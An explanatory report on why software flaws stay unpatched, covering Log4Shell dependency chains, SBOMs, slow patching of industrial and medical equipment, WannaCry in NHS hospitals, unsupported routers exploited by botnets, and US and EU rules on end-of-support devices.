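Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep records, called logs, of events such as logins and errors. In versions with the Log4Shell flaw, if a message contained a certain pattern of characters, Log4j treated it as an instruction to look something up on another computer. An attacker could use this to make the program fetch and run hostile code. The attacker only had to get the pattern into something the program would log, such as a username, a chat message or the line of text a web browser sends to identify itself.

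Apache published a fix for Log4j in December 2021, then three more releases that month because the first did not solve every related problem. Administrators who had patched at once had to patch again. But many owners of vulnerable systems could do nothing with a new version of Log4j, because their copy had come as part of another product.

A dependency is a component that a program needs. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment-booking program. Its developers used an existing library to search records, and that library uses Log4j. Log4j is then a direct dependency of the search library and an indirect dependency of the booking program. The booking program's developers may never have noticed that they were using Log4j, and the hospital has even less reason to know about it.

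Developers can also bundle a component by copying its compiled code into their own package. Java developers often do this so that a product arrives as one file that runs anywhere. Some also rename the copied code so it doesn't clash with another version of the same component. A search of the hospital's server for a file called Log4j might then find nothing, even though the vulnerable code is running there.

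Java projects usually specify one exact version of each component, so they do not pick up a new release automatically. The search library's maintainers have to change the version number and publish an update. The booking company then has to adopt that update, test its product and ship it before the hospital can install the fix. If a fix has to pass through five packages in turn, and each maintainer has a 90% chance of passing it on within a month, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even then, the hospital might wait five months.

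Developers such as the booking company can sometimes take a short cut by setting their build system to use the fixed Log4j regardless of which version the search library specifies, as long as the two still work together. This fails for a bundled copy because the build system can't identify it as a separate component. The hospital usually can't do this because it receives a finished program. An administrator with access to the files could delete the dangerous part of Log4j by hand, as many did in December 2021, but might break the product or lose the supplier's support. Administrators can't do even that on a sealed appliance. Device makers face the same chain when someone finds a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that many of them build into their products.

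In December 2021, Google's Open Source Insights team counted more than 35,000 packages affected by Log4Shell in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java components, or over 8% of the total. That count included packages that used only a harmless part of Log4j. About 17,000 packages, or roughly 4%, used the vulnerable part. In the first count, more than 80% of the packages depended on Log4j indirectly, through other packages, and some were as many as nine steps away from it.

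Neither number measures how many machines were at risk. A package may belong to an abandoned hobby project or run on a million servers, and privately sold commercial products do not appear in Maven Central. Security Magazine's *Log4j incident response within the community shows collaboration and dedication to security* notes that no comprehensive list of Log4j users exists.

### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

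The main official study is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board was a US panel of government and industry experts, loosely modelled on the body that investigates transport accidents, and this was its first case. It consulted about 80 organisations and individuals over 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) later explained that taking part was voluntary. Organisations that had handled the flaw badly had less reason to volunteer, so the board may have heard a somewhat too favourable account.

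Its best-known conclusion was still that Log4j was an "endemic vulnerability". It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "many years to come, perhaps a decade or longer", as README's *‘Once-in-a-generation’ Log4j vulnerability could linger for a decade* reported. In medicine, an endemic disease is one that is always present in a population. Here the term means that defenders should expect to keep finding vulnerable copies long after the emergency has passed. The forecast came from expert judgement rather than a survival curve, so "a decade" is not a measured lifetime.

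Much of the effort went into finding Log4j. One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year's work for 18 people, according to iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*. The organisations that did best already knew where and how they used Log4j, but CPO Magazine reports that few had this knowledge and that most suffered substantial delays. They also had to weigh the search against disruption to their operations and other security work.

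Asking suppliers often didn't settle the matter. CISA kept a public list of vendors and the status of their products, based on information that people sent in. *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, found about 2,100 vendors on the list. Around a third had fixed the flaw. For more than half, the list did not show whether their products had the flaw or whether the vendor had fixed it, so a customer who checked would often have found no answer. Many of those products may have been safe.

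### Why downloads do not show how many systems are exposed

Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions three years after the disclosure. A fixed version was available free from the same place, so this is good evidence that many developers do not update the components they use. The share of systems running Log4j that can be attacked may be higher or lower than 13%, because the figure counts only downloads.

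Most downloads from Maven Central come from build systems, the programs that assemble software from its components. A build system may download the same file every time it runs. Suppose one company rebuilds a test program with an old Log4j 100 times a day, downloading it each time, and never puts the program on the internet. It adds about 3,000 vulnerable downloads a month but no exposed systems. Suppose another company downloaded Log4j once in 2020 and copied it into 5,000 appliances that are still in service. It adds nothing to this month's downloads, although it may have 5,000 exposed systems.

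The share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable versions could understate how many systems are vulnerable. Old installations produce no downloads, and they are the least likely to have the fix. Many large companies also keep a local store of components, so a single download can supply thousands of programs. The share could also overstate the problem, because a researcher may download an old version to study it, and a program may contain the vulnerable code without ever logging anything an outsider can influence.

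Scans of deployed machines come closer to measuring the right quantity, but they miss equipment that its owners have forgotten, and Log4Shell is especially hard for them to detect. A scan from the internet can test whether a server responds to the attack pattern, but it may try the wrong input, because products differ in which text they log. A scan from inside can search a machine's files, but only if the owner can run it there.

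### What went well

In July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that attackers had generally exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, and that it knew of no significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure. A huge number of vulnerable systems therefore does not always lead to equally widespread damage.

There are several plausible reasons. Defenders treated the flaw as an emergency and fixed many of the most exposed services within days. Filters stopped the cruder attacks. As with the PHP flaw, attackers also had to adapt their methods to each product, because text that reaches the log through one program's login page may never reach it in another.

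HealthITSecurity points out that the board could not have known about every attack, because organisations in most sectors had no duty to report them. The board's finding also covers only the first seven months. Computer Weekly's *Log4Shell on its way to becoming endemic* quotes the board's leaders as saying that new compromises and new groups of attackers had been discovered even during their short review.

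In November 2022, four months after the board's report, CISA disclosed that hackers sponsored by the Iranian government had used Log4Shell to break into a US federal agency as early as that February. They entered through a server running VMware Horizon, a remote desktop product that contained Log4j. VMware had already released a fix, and in December 2021 CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with the flaw. The fix had passed through the whole chain of suppliers, but the agency left one machine unpatched, as Equifax had.

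The next Log4Shell may not turn out as mildly. If the need to tailor each attack to a product held attackers back in 2021, a model that can do the tailoring removes some of that protection. An AI agent could install a trial copy of a product, find which inputs reach the log and test an exploit against it. This work used to take a skilled person's time for every target. Defenders could use the same model to find vulnerable copies in their own systems, but they would still have to wait for their suppliers' updates.

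### Would a list of ingredients help?

The remedy people propose most often is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. When a new flaw appears, the owner searches these lists to find which products contain the vulnerable component. In the hospital's case, a search for Log4j would bring up the booking program within minutes, before its maker had said anything.

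That would have helped in 2021, when, iTnews notes, the software industry's slowness in providing such lists made it hard for response teams to tell whether Log4j was in their systems. The experience of organisations that already knew where they used Log4j also suggests that the information is valuable, but does not prove it, because an organisation with good records probably also has more staff and better patching.

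An SBOM's completeness depends on how it was made. A tool that reads a developer's declared components will include indirect dependencies if it follows the whole chain, but it may miss a bundled copy that nobody declared. Some SBOMs list only the first level of dependencies. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of whose duties apply from December 2027, requires makers of digital products to draw up an SBOM, but the SBOM has to cover only the top-level dependencies. Log4j lay deeper than that in more than 80% of the packages in Google's first count. An SBOM also needs updating with every release, and someone would have to create one for each older product already in use.

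Searching the files themselves avoids some of these problems. In December 2021 several organisations published free tools that opened Java packages, including packages nested inside other packages, and looked for the vulnerable code. These tools check what is on the machine, regardless of what the maker declared. Owners of sealed appliances cannot run programs on them, so an SBOM from the maker may be their only source of information.

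Even an accurate list can produce too many alarms, because a product may contain a vulnerable component but never use the faulty part. An owner with hundreds of products can't investigate every match. Makers can state whether a particular flaw affects their product in a companion document called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). This saves customers much of the work, but they have to trust the maker's analysis, and a maker that is slow to ship fixes may also be slow to publish these statements.

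SBOMs could help attackers look up which products contain a newly disclosed flaw, as some companies worry, but attackers can already test products themselves or try an attack on every server they can reach. Owners have more to gain, because they often know less about what is in their systems than an attacker who has taken the product apart.

Getting rid of shared components would be a worse answer. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure* describes the board's view that companies make a trade-off when they use Log4j instead of writing their own logging code. If thousands of companies each wrote their own, one flaw would no longer affect them all, but each version would have its own mistakes and fewer people looking for them. A shared component also needs to be fixed only once at the source.

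An SBOM could not have prevented the Equifax breach by itself. It would have shown that the portal contained Struts, but someone still had to search it, identify who maintained the portal and make sure that person installed the fix. The lead developer already knew that the portal used Struts, and the security team already knew about the flaw. Equifax needed a process to bring these two pieces of information together. An SBOM can support that process if it is part of a maintained asset inventory.

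The list would help the hospital less. Its staff would know on the first day that the booking program was vulnerable, and could disconnect it or press the supplier for an update, but they could not repair it until the supplier acted.

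## Industrial and medical equipment that is seldom patched

A hospital can usually install an update on its booking server and restart it the same night the supplier releases it. It has less freedom to do this with an MRI scanner, and a chemical plant has even less with the computers that control its reactors. Engineers call such equipment operational technology (OT), which means computers that monitor or control physical processes. Owners of OT often install fixes months late, and some of its weaknesses have no fix.

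### What the equipment does

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that runs a machine or part of a process. At a water works, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank. The PLC compares this with the level the operator has chosen (the set point) and opens a valve if the level is too low. The sensor then measures again. Such a cycle can last from milliseconds to minutes, according to *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards institute's handbook for this equipment.

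A utility with tanks and pumps across a region monitors its programmable logic controllers (PLCs) from a control centre, using a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A central server collects readings from each site every few seconds or minutes, shows them on the operators' screens, and sends back new set points. Engineers write each PLC's program on another computer, the engineering workstation, and load it from there. Both the PLCs and these ordinary-looking computers need patches.

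### Why owners wait

Many industrial processes run continuously, so restarting a computer may mean stopping production. Stouffer and colleagues note that owners often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some sites are also remote, so a technician has to travel to them.

The equipment's owner usually depends on one supplier for support and can lose that support by installing other software without the supplier's approval. The owner and the supplier both need to test an update before it is installed. Some systems also need revalidation, in which engineers show again that the system works as intended after the change. Revalidation matters most for safety systems, which shut down a process if, for example, the pressure rises too high.

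Older equipment is also harder to patch. According to the handbook, OT often lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers. A control room may therefore run its software on a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. The owner may be unable to upgrade Windows if the supplier has approved the control software only for the old version.

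Even checking for missing patches carries some risk, because a scanner that queries a controller can disrupt its operation. The handbook advises owners to test scanning tools on an offline system first, or to listen to network traffic instead. The survival curves for company computers are based on scanner records, which therefore probably include few PLCs.

### One fix, from advisory to installation

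If Microsoft publishes a fix for a Windows flaw that would let an intruder take over a water utility's SCADA server, the utility first has to learn that the flaw affects its control system. CISA publishes advisories on industrial products, but not every maker reports its flaws to CISA, so the utility also needs to follow its supplier's notices. An engineer then checks the inventory for the affected version.

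The handbook refers owners to IEC 62443-2-3, the part of an international industrial security standard on patching. Under that standard, the supplier next tests whether the Windows patch works with its control software and tells customers the result. The utility then runs its own tests, ideally on a spare system, because a patch can stop some function of the control software from working. In the meantime, the utility may restrict access to the server as a compensating control.

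Finally, the utility installs the patch during a planned outage, restarts the server, and checks that readings, alarms and commands still work. If it had a second server, it could update one server while the other ran, which might avoid the wait for an outage.

Without a duplicate, most of the delay is spent waiting for the next shutdown. Suppose that testing takes two months, a plant stops once a year, and advisories arrive at random times. The plant would install a fix eight months after the advisory on average, and 14 months after it at worst. Among many such plants, with shutdowns spread evenly over the year, about 92% would still lack the fix after three months, compared with roughly a fifth of instances in Qualys's data on company computers. Patching can therefore be very slow even if nobody overlooks an advisory or a server.

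### Flaws for which the maker offers no fix

The utility in this example had a patch to wait for, but some advisories offer none. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which introduces the OT security company's yearly review, reports that 25% of the advisories the company examined for 2025 offered no patch or mitigation. The company's press release, Dragos (2026), gives 26%. Neither announcement gives the number of advisories. For scale, EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counts 508 industrial advisories from CISA in 2025, and a quarter of those would be about 130.

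The share without a patch may be higher than a quarter, because an advisory with only a firewall rule still counts as offering a mitigation. But some makers will ship a fix later, so not all of these gaps are permanent.

Customers may also not be warned about flaws in their equipment. In several incidents, Dragos told manufacturers that attackers were already using a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. The shorter disclosure deadlines from Anthropic and Project Zero might let owners take other precautions sooner, unless Anthropic agrees to a later date for critical infrastructure.

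### Controllers that obey any command

Some equipment is open to attack even when its software has no errors. Equipment that uses Modbus, a 1979 communication protocol still common in industry, is an example. A Modbus message to the water works' PLC contains a device address, a code for an action such as "write", the memory location to change, and the new value. The original protocol has no field for a password or digital signature. An intruder who can reach the PLC can therefore change the set point, and the PLC will treat the command as if the operator had sent it.

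Even if the maker fixed every programming mistake in this PLC, the attack would still work. Adding authentication, a check on who sent the command, requires a change to the protocol that the PLC, the server and the workstation all have to support. A secure version of Modbus has existed since 2018, but some older controllers lack the memory or computing power for such features, so their owners would have to replace them.

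Security researchers call such products "insecure by design". Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*, a study from 2022, disclosed 56 vulnerabilities in equipment from ten makers, and Forescout later raised the total to 61 from 13 makers. The findings fall into four groups:

- insecure protocols for engineering work
- weak encryption or broken authentication
- insecure firmware updates (firmware is the software built into a device)
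- normal functions that let an attacker run code.

Only nine of the 56 flaws involved protocols with no authentication at all, and makers may be able to repair some of the others, such as a broken password check, with new firmware. But Forescout thinks full protection requires makers to change both firmware and protocols and owners to install the changes, and it expects this to take a very long time. None of the systems it analysed could verify a digital signature on the control program, so a PLC could not check whether its program came from an engineer or an intruder.

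Security certificates were little help in spotting these products, since 74% of the affected product families had some form of certification. Forescout attributes this partly to evaluations that were narrow in scope and focused on whether functions worked. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) reports at least one trivial vulnerability in each of the 45 product families inspected. Two of the three authors work at Forescout, which sells monitoring for such networks, so this is not independent confirmation.

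A readiness claim based on counting patched CVEs can miss design weaknesses, which Forescout found have not always received CVE numbers. Some controllers have been protected because few people understand their undocumented protocols. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two weeks of one person's work to decode a single protocol, and five to six months for a complex system with several. An AI model that is good at analysing compiled programs could probably shorten that work.

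### How many controllers can outsiders reach?

To exploit a flaw in a controller, an attacker must first be able to send it a message. Forescout used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, to find more than 5,000 of the devices affected by the flaws in its study. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), written with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, reports nearly 20 million "OT-related devices" visible on the internet, after a 332% rise in exposed devices and services.

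These figures differ so much largely because Forescout looked only for the products in its study, while "OT-related" can cover far more than controllers. The 20 million is therefore not a count of PLCs that anyone could take over. Palo Alto Networks also sells firewalls, so it benefits from reporting a large number.

*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), an academic study, scanned the internet for 15 common OT protocols and found that owners had left flaws unpatched for years after disclosure. People who connect a controller directly to the internet are probably less careful than most, so this finding may not apply to a typical plant. But attackers can find these controllers with the same tools the researchers used, and Dragos reports that politically motivated hackers already target internet-exposed operator screens and open protocols such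 as Modbus.

Internet scans also miss controllers that an intruder could reach through a company's office network. Dragos found poor separation between the office and control networks in 81% of its assessments. Its clients may not be representative, but the result suggests that a controller may be at risk even if Shodan doesn't list it.

### WannaCry in English hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment, and it could spread between Windows machines by itself. It struck England's National Health Service (NHS) on 12 May 2017, although Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited in March. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, records that NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent alerts on 17 March, 56 days before the outbreak, and again on 28 April. Both alerts asked trusts, the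 organisations that run hospitals and other services, to install the fix.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. It locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption without infection, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No organisation reported harm to a patient. The damage would probably have been worse if a researcher had not found a way that evening to stop the program from locking more machines.

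NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. These devices could therefore have had the fix before the outbreak. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, but NHS Digital said XP accounted for a minority of the problems. It also said that properly managed firewalls would have protected trusts whether or not they had patched.

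Medical equipment was harder to protect. NHS England identified 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, not counting equipment that staff had disconnected as a precaution. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in. Their makers generally managed the software, trusts could not install updates themselves, and NHS officials said the makers' support was often poor. A trust could isolate a scanner from the network, but staff then could not send its images to doctors in other parts of the hospital.

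In April 2017 the national authorities knew that a fix existed, but they did not know which trusts had installed it because they had no formal way to check. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

Patching sped up once the attack began. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 3,486 family doctors' practices, or 44%, had installed the necessary patches. Microsoft also issued a fix for Windows XP, but this was an exception to its end-of-life policy, and owners of old equipment cannot count on another.

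### Medical devices bought before the rules changed

Since 2023, US law has required makers seeking approval for new internet-capable medical devices to have a plan for supplying security fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it doesn't usually need to review changes made only to improve security. Makers still have to test that a patched device works safely, but they can't always blame FDA review for a late patch. The law helps less with the scanners and pumps that hospitals already owned, which may stay in use for many years.

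Some of those devices may have no one left to maintain them. A recent opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of an infusion pump (a device that delivers drugs into the bloodstream) whose maker has changed owners twice. According to the article, such equipment often has no available source code and no remaining supplier. The article gives no figures on how common this is. It argues for protecting compiled programs without patching them.

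Hospitals also contain industrial equipment. Forescout searched its records of more than 18 million devices on customers' networks and found close to 30,000 that its OT:ICEFALL study had identified as vulnerable. Healthcare was among the sectors with the most vulnerable devices, after manufacturing, mainly because large buildings use controllers for functions such as heating and ventilation. A hospital that patched all its scanners could therefore still have a vulnerable controller in its ventilation system.

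### The operators' case for waiting

Plant operators have good reasons not to install every fix immediately. Stouffer and colleagues warn that a patch that removes a vulnerability can create a greater risk to production or safety. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update showed the danger of sending the same untested change to many machines at once, although it was not meant to fix a vulnerability.

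Operators can also point out that few industrial flaws seem urgent. Dragos judged that 3% of the flaws it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action (its press release gives 2%), 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or a compensating control, and 27% needed no work. EmberOT, which also sells OT security, found that only 29 (1.3%) of 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025 were confirmed to have been used in real attacks. Patching would not have stopped every intrusion, since 73% of the incidents Dragos has investigated involved stolen credentials for remote access.

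This is a strong argument against rushing every patch, but a weaker one for leaving flaws open until the next shutdown. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the control network in only 46% of its assessments, so there have probably been more attacks than the confirmed count. Waiting also depends on compensating controls such as isolation, and the same assessments often found poor separation between networks.

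The low attack rate also reflects how much skilled work an industrial attack used to require. Suppose a plant would lose one day of production by shutting down early to patch a flaw, and the rushed patch has a 1% chance of causing a ten-day outage. The expected loss from patching early is then 1.1 days. If an attack through the flaw would stop the plant for 30 days and has a 1% chance of happening before the planned shutdown, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 days, so the operator should wait. If AI tools raised the chance of attack to 5%, the expected loss from waiting would be 1.5 days, and the operator should patch early.

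More flaws can change the decision even if each one is unlikely to be used. Suppose 20 flaws are open, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to an attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 18%, so waiting would lose about 5.5 days on average. Installing all 20 patches in one early shutdown would lose about 2.8 days, including the risk that one of them is faulty. An operator who judges each flaw separately would wait every time and lose more days on average.

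## Devices that no longer receive fixes

A plant operator who postpones a patch can install it at the next shutdown, but the owner of a router past its end of life has no patch to install because the maker has stopped writing them. According to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the maker has also stopped monitoring the product for defects. As a result, if researchers find a flaw in a newer model, owners of the old one may not hear that theirs has it too.

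### How products lose support and stay in use

A maker earns money from a router once, but pays to support it every year. Engineers have to add each fix to that model's firmware, test it on the hardware and publish it. Makers therefore usually end support a few years after they stop selling a model. A router's chip also relies on driver software from the chip company, and if that company stops fixing the driver, the router's maker may be unable to fix it. Support can also end because a maker goes bankrupt or drops a product line. Some cheap devices are sold with no way to receive updates at all.

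Devices keep working after support ends. A ten-year-old router still connects the house to the internet, and nothing on it shows that its maker has stopped issuing fixes. The maker may have announced the end date on its website, but a tenant who found the router in the flat has no reason to look there. A company that knows its firewall is no longer supported may still put off replacing it, because its staff would have to buy a new one, transfer hundreds of rules and take the network down for an evening.

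Organisations with large budgets have the same problem. In 2025, GAO reviewed the 11 federal computer systems most in need of modernisation and found that four used unsupported hardware or software, according to Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026).

Support can also end while a product is still very popular. Microsoft stopped free general security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025. Many owners could not move to Windows 11 because it requires a newer processor and a security chip that their PCs lacked. Microsoft offered a temporary extension, often for a fee, to owners who enrolled their PCs. One PC in an office may therefore still get fixes while an identical one does not. When the extension runs out, owners must again decide what to do with an unsupported PC.

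Phones lose support much as routers do. An Android phone needs fixes from Google, the chip company and the phone's maker, and it can still make calls and run apps after one of them stops supplying fixes.

### Why nobody has a full count

Devices that no longer receive fixes are hard to count. Sales figures don't show how many of the routers a company sold are still in use. Internet scans miss the many home routers that don't respond to unsolicited traffic, as well as the cameras and printers behind them. When a device does respond, the response may not include its exact model. Researchers also have to look up when support for each model ended, and makers publish these dates in different formats. CISA is promoting a standard format called OpenEoX.

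Counts of Windows 10 PCs and old phones are also imprecise. Website visitor data can be used to estimate the share of visitors on Windows 10, but it doesn't show which of those PCs get the extended updates, and it misses PCs rarely used to browse the web, such as one running a shop's till. An Android phone's version number doesn't show whether the phone is still supported, because some manufacturers keep sending security fixes to phones on older versions.

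Owners could count their own equipment, but many have not. The White House budget office told US agencies to complete inventories of their networked devices, from building controls to laboratory equipment, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that 15 of the 22 civilian agencies it reviewed had an inventory two years after the deadline. Ten had recorded all the required details, such as software versions, and only seven met all the requirements.

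That was still a large improvement on December 2024, when only three agencies had an inventory. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) gives some reasons for the delay. The housing department's new tracking system found more than 160 devices that the old one had missed. NASA officials knew of no tool that could reliably tell office computers, smart devices and industrial equipment apart. These inventories also cover supported devices, so they don't show how many are past end of life. But if agencies under government orders struggle to list what they own, a household or a small clinic is unlikely to do better.

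CISA has compiled but not published a list of unsupported "edge devices", the firewalls, routers and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the outside world. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the list covers the devices most common in the federal government and that other owners should ask their suppliers.

### Old routers as cover for attacks on others

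Attackers can use an old router to attack other people as well as to steal from its owner. Some owners overlook this and consider the router safe enough because their home network contains nothing worth stealing.

Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, broke into American critical infrastructure. SecurityWeek lists communications, utilities and transportation among its targets. Because security staff might notice a connection from China, the group sent its traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices, which made it appear to come from ordinary American addresses. The hijacked routers, which the group controlled as a network, were known as the KV Botnet. The Justice Department found that the vast majority were Cisco and NetGear models that were vulnerable because they had reached end of life, meaning their manufacturers no longer issued security fixes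 for them.

In January 2024 the department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had sent commands to hundreds of these routers to delete the malware and cut their connection to the botnet. The FBI could not patch the routers because their makers no longer produced security updates for them. According to OCCRP's *US*, the authorities warned that Volt Typhoon or other hackers could attack the cleaned routers again.

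The "hundreds" are the infected routers that the FBI reached, and many more routers may have had the same flaws. But a group needs only hundreds of devices to hide its traffic. If owners replaced 99% of a million vulnerable routers, the remaining 10,000 would be more than enough for a botnet of this size. The percentage of devices protected is therefore a poor measure of the danger from this kind of attack.

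Criminals use old routers in a similar way. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warned the public about malware called TheMoon. According to the American Hospital Association (2025), TheMoon can infect a router without its password by scanning for open ports, the numbered channels through which a device accepts connections, and sending a command to a vulnerable script. Some infected routers had remote administration switched on, which lets someone change the settings from outside the home.

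The criminals then installed proxies, programs that pass on other people's traffic. *FBI FLASH* (2025), from WaterISAC, a security centre for water utilities, names two services that targeted such routers, 5Socks and Anyproxy. Customers pay these services to make their traffic appear to come from someone else's home. If a bank blocks that home's internet address after a fraud attempt, it may lock out the family that owns the router, while the criminal moves to another one.

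The FBI warned that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. That is a useful rule for households, but makers have ended support for many newer models too.

The owner of a hijacked router often notices nothing, while victims elsewhere bear most of the damage. Much of the benefit of replacing it would therefore go to other people, though the owner would pay. Better information alone may not persuade enough owners to do so, which is an argument for rules or for having internet providers replace the devices.

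Unsupported devices can also seriously harm their owners, especially organisations. A firewall or a gateway for remote workers has to accept connections from the internet and has access to the internal network. Andersen warned that an attacker who takes over such a device can move on to other systems, disrupt operations and steal data.

### What the US government requires of its own agencies

CISA responded in February 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it also applies to some of their contractors, including those that manage network hardware for an agency. It does not apply to industrial control equipment, military systems or cloud services approved through the government's FedRAMP programme. CISA encourages other companies, hospitals, local governments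 and households to follow the directive but does not require them to.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software on edge devices if a supported version exists and the update would not harm a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove devices on the list whose support ends by that date, and extend the inventory to all edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
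| 5 August 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding such devices and removing them before support ends |

Agencies have to pay for the new equipment themselves. Andersen said the one-year period gives them time for a thorough inventory and lets them spread the cost over more than one budget year. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026) reports that CISA does not fine agencies that miss a deadline, but that CISA and the White House budget office track compliance.

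Progress is hard to judge from outside. Eight months after the directive, ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (October 2026) reported that the council of federal security chiefs was running a "sprint" to assess how quickly agencies could deal with these devices using their existing money and staff. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reported that the council was trying to speed up replacement. Neither article gives the number of devices removed, and the first deadline for removal has not yet passed.

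The August 2027 deadline applies to devices that agencies have identified, so an agency could meet it with a forgotten router still running in a field office. GAO's findings on inventories suggest this is a real possibility. The timetable also shows that replacement is slow even for a well-resourced owner under legal orders. Agencies have up to 18 months to remove devices that already lacked support when CISA issued the directive. By comparison, Anthropic's new disclosure policy gives makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw.

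CISA's fact sheet recommends replacement because it is the only lasting remedy for most of these devices. Until the new device arrives, the owner should install the maker's last update, which fixes the flaws known at that time but none found since. A few owners can instead install a free operating system for routers, such as OpenWrt, whose volunteers continue to fix flaws in some models long after the maker has stopped. But installing one takes some skill, and many devices have too little memory or are locked against other software.

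New devices also have end-of-life dates. A buyer who chooses a cheap firewall with two years of support left will soon have to replace it, which is why the directive ends with a permanent process rather than a one-time removal.

### European rules for makers

Under Article 13 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), a maker must handle a product's vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission's guidance is that products likely to stay in use for more than five years should have longer support.

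The Act also requires makers to keep security updates available for at least ten years after a product goes on the market, but they need not write new ones after support ends. If support lasts five years, the maker has to keep the old updates online for the next five, which helps someone who resets the device or buys it second-hand.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available.

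The duty to report also covers old products. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, it applies no matter when the product went on the market, and it continues after support ends. But makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, and once the support period is over they don't have to fix the flaws they report. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes makers as responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's "full operational lifecycle", which overstates their legal duty if owners keep the product beyond its support period.

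The reports could still help, although makers that have gone out of business won't file them. If a maker reports that attackers are exploiting a ten-year-old camera, authorities can warn owners to unplug it.

The UK requires less. Since April 2024, makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Buyers can use that period to compare devices, but the rules do not say how long it must be, so a maker can comply by promising very little support.

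### Why new rules take years to reach old devices

Products that went on the EU market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. Lawmakers had practical reasons for this, since a maker may no longer have the tools or staff to rebuild ten-year-old firmware, it set the original price without expecting years of extra support, and a company that has closed cannot comply.

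Suppose people keep each router for ten years and makers sell the same number every year. When the new rules start in December 2027, all routers in use would predate them. That share would fall to 70% by December 2030, half by December 2032 and zero by December 2037. In reality, some people would keep their routers longer.

The new routers would lose support too. If makers supported each one for only five years after sale and owners kept it for ten, half of all routers in use would be unsupported, even after every old one had been replaced. With eight years of support, the share would be 20%. In general, if support lasts *s* years and devices stay in use for *L* years, the unsupported share is 1 − *s*/*L*. The Commission's insistence that five years is only a minimum therefore matters a great deal, and so does whether regulators enforce it.

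Governments could shorten the wait by acting on devices already in use. Directive 26-02 does this, but only for one owner's equipment. Internet providers that own their customers' routers could replace them. Paying households to hand in old routers might also work, though it would miss people who don't know they have one.

### A new flaw in an old product

When someone finds a flaw in a supported product, the maker can ship a fix, and the number of vulnerable machines starts to fall. If the product is no longer supported, each device stays vulnerable until its owner removes or isolates it.

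In the router example with five years of support, the unsupported routers are between five and ten years old, so on average they will be used for another two and a half years. A flaw found today in all of them would stay open for about 900 days per device. Qualys's data on company computers imply roughly 70 days per instance of a flaw over the first year. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because Qualys's figure leaves out exposure after that year.

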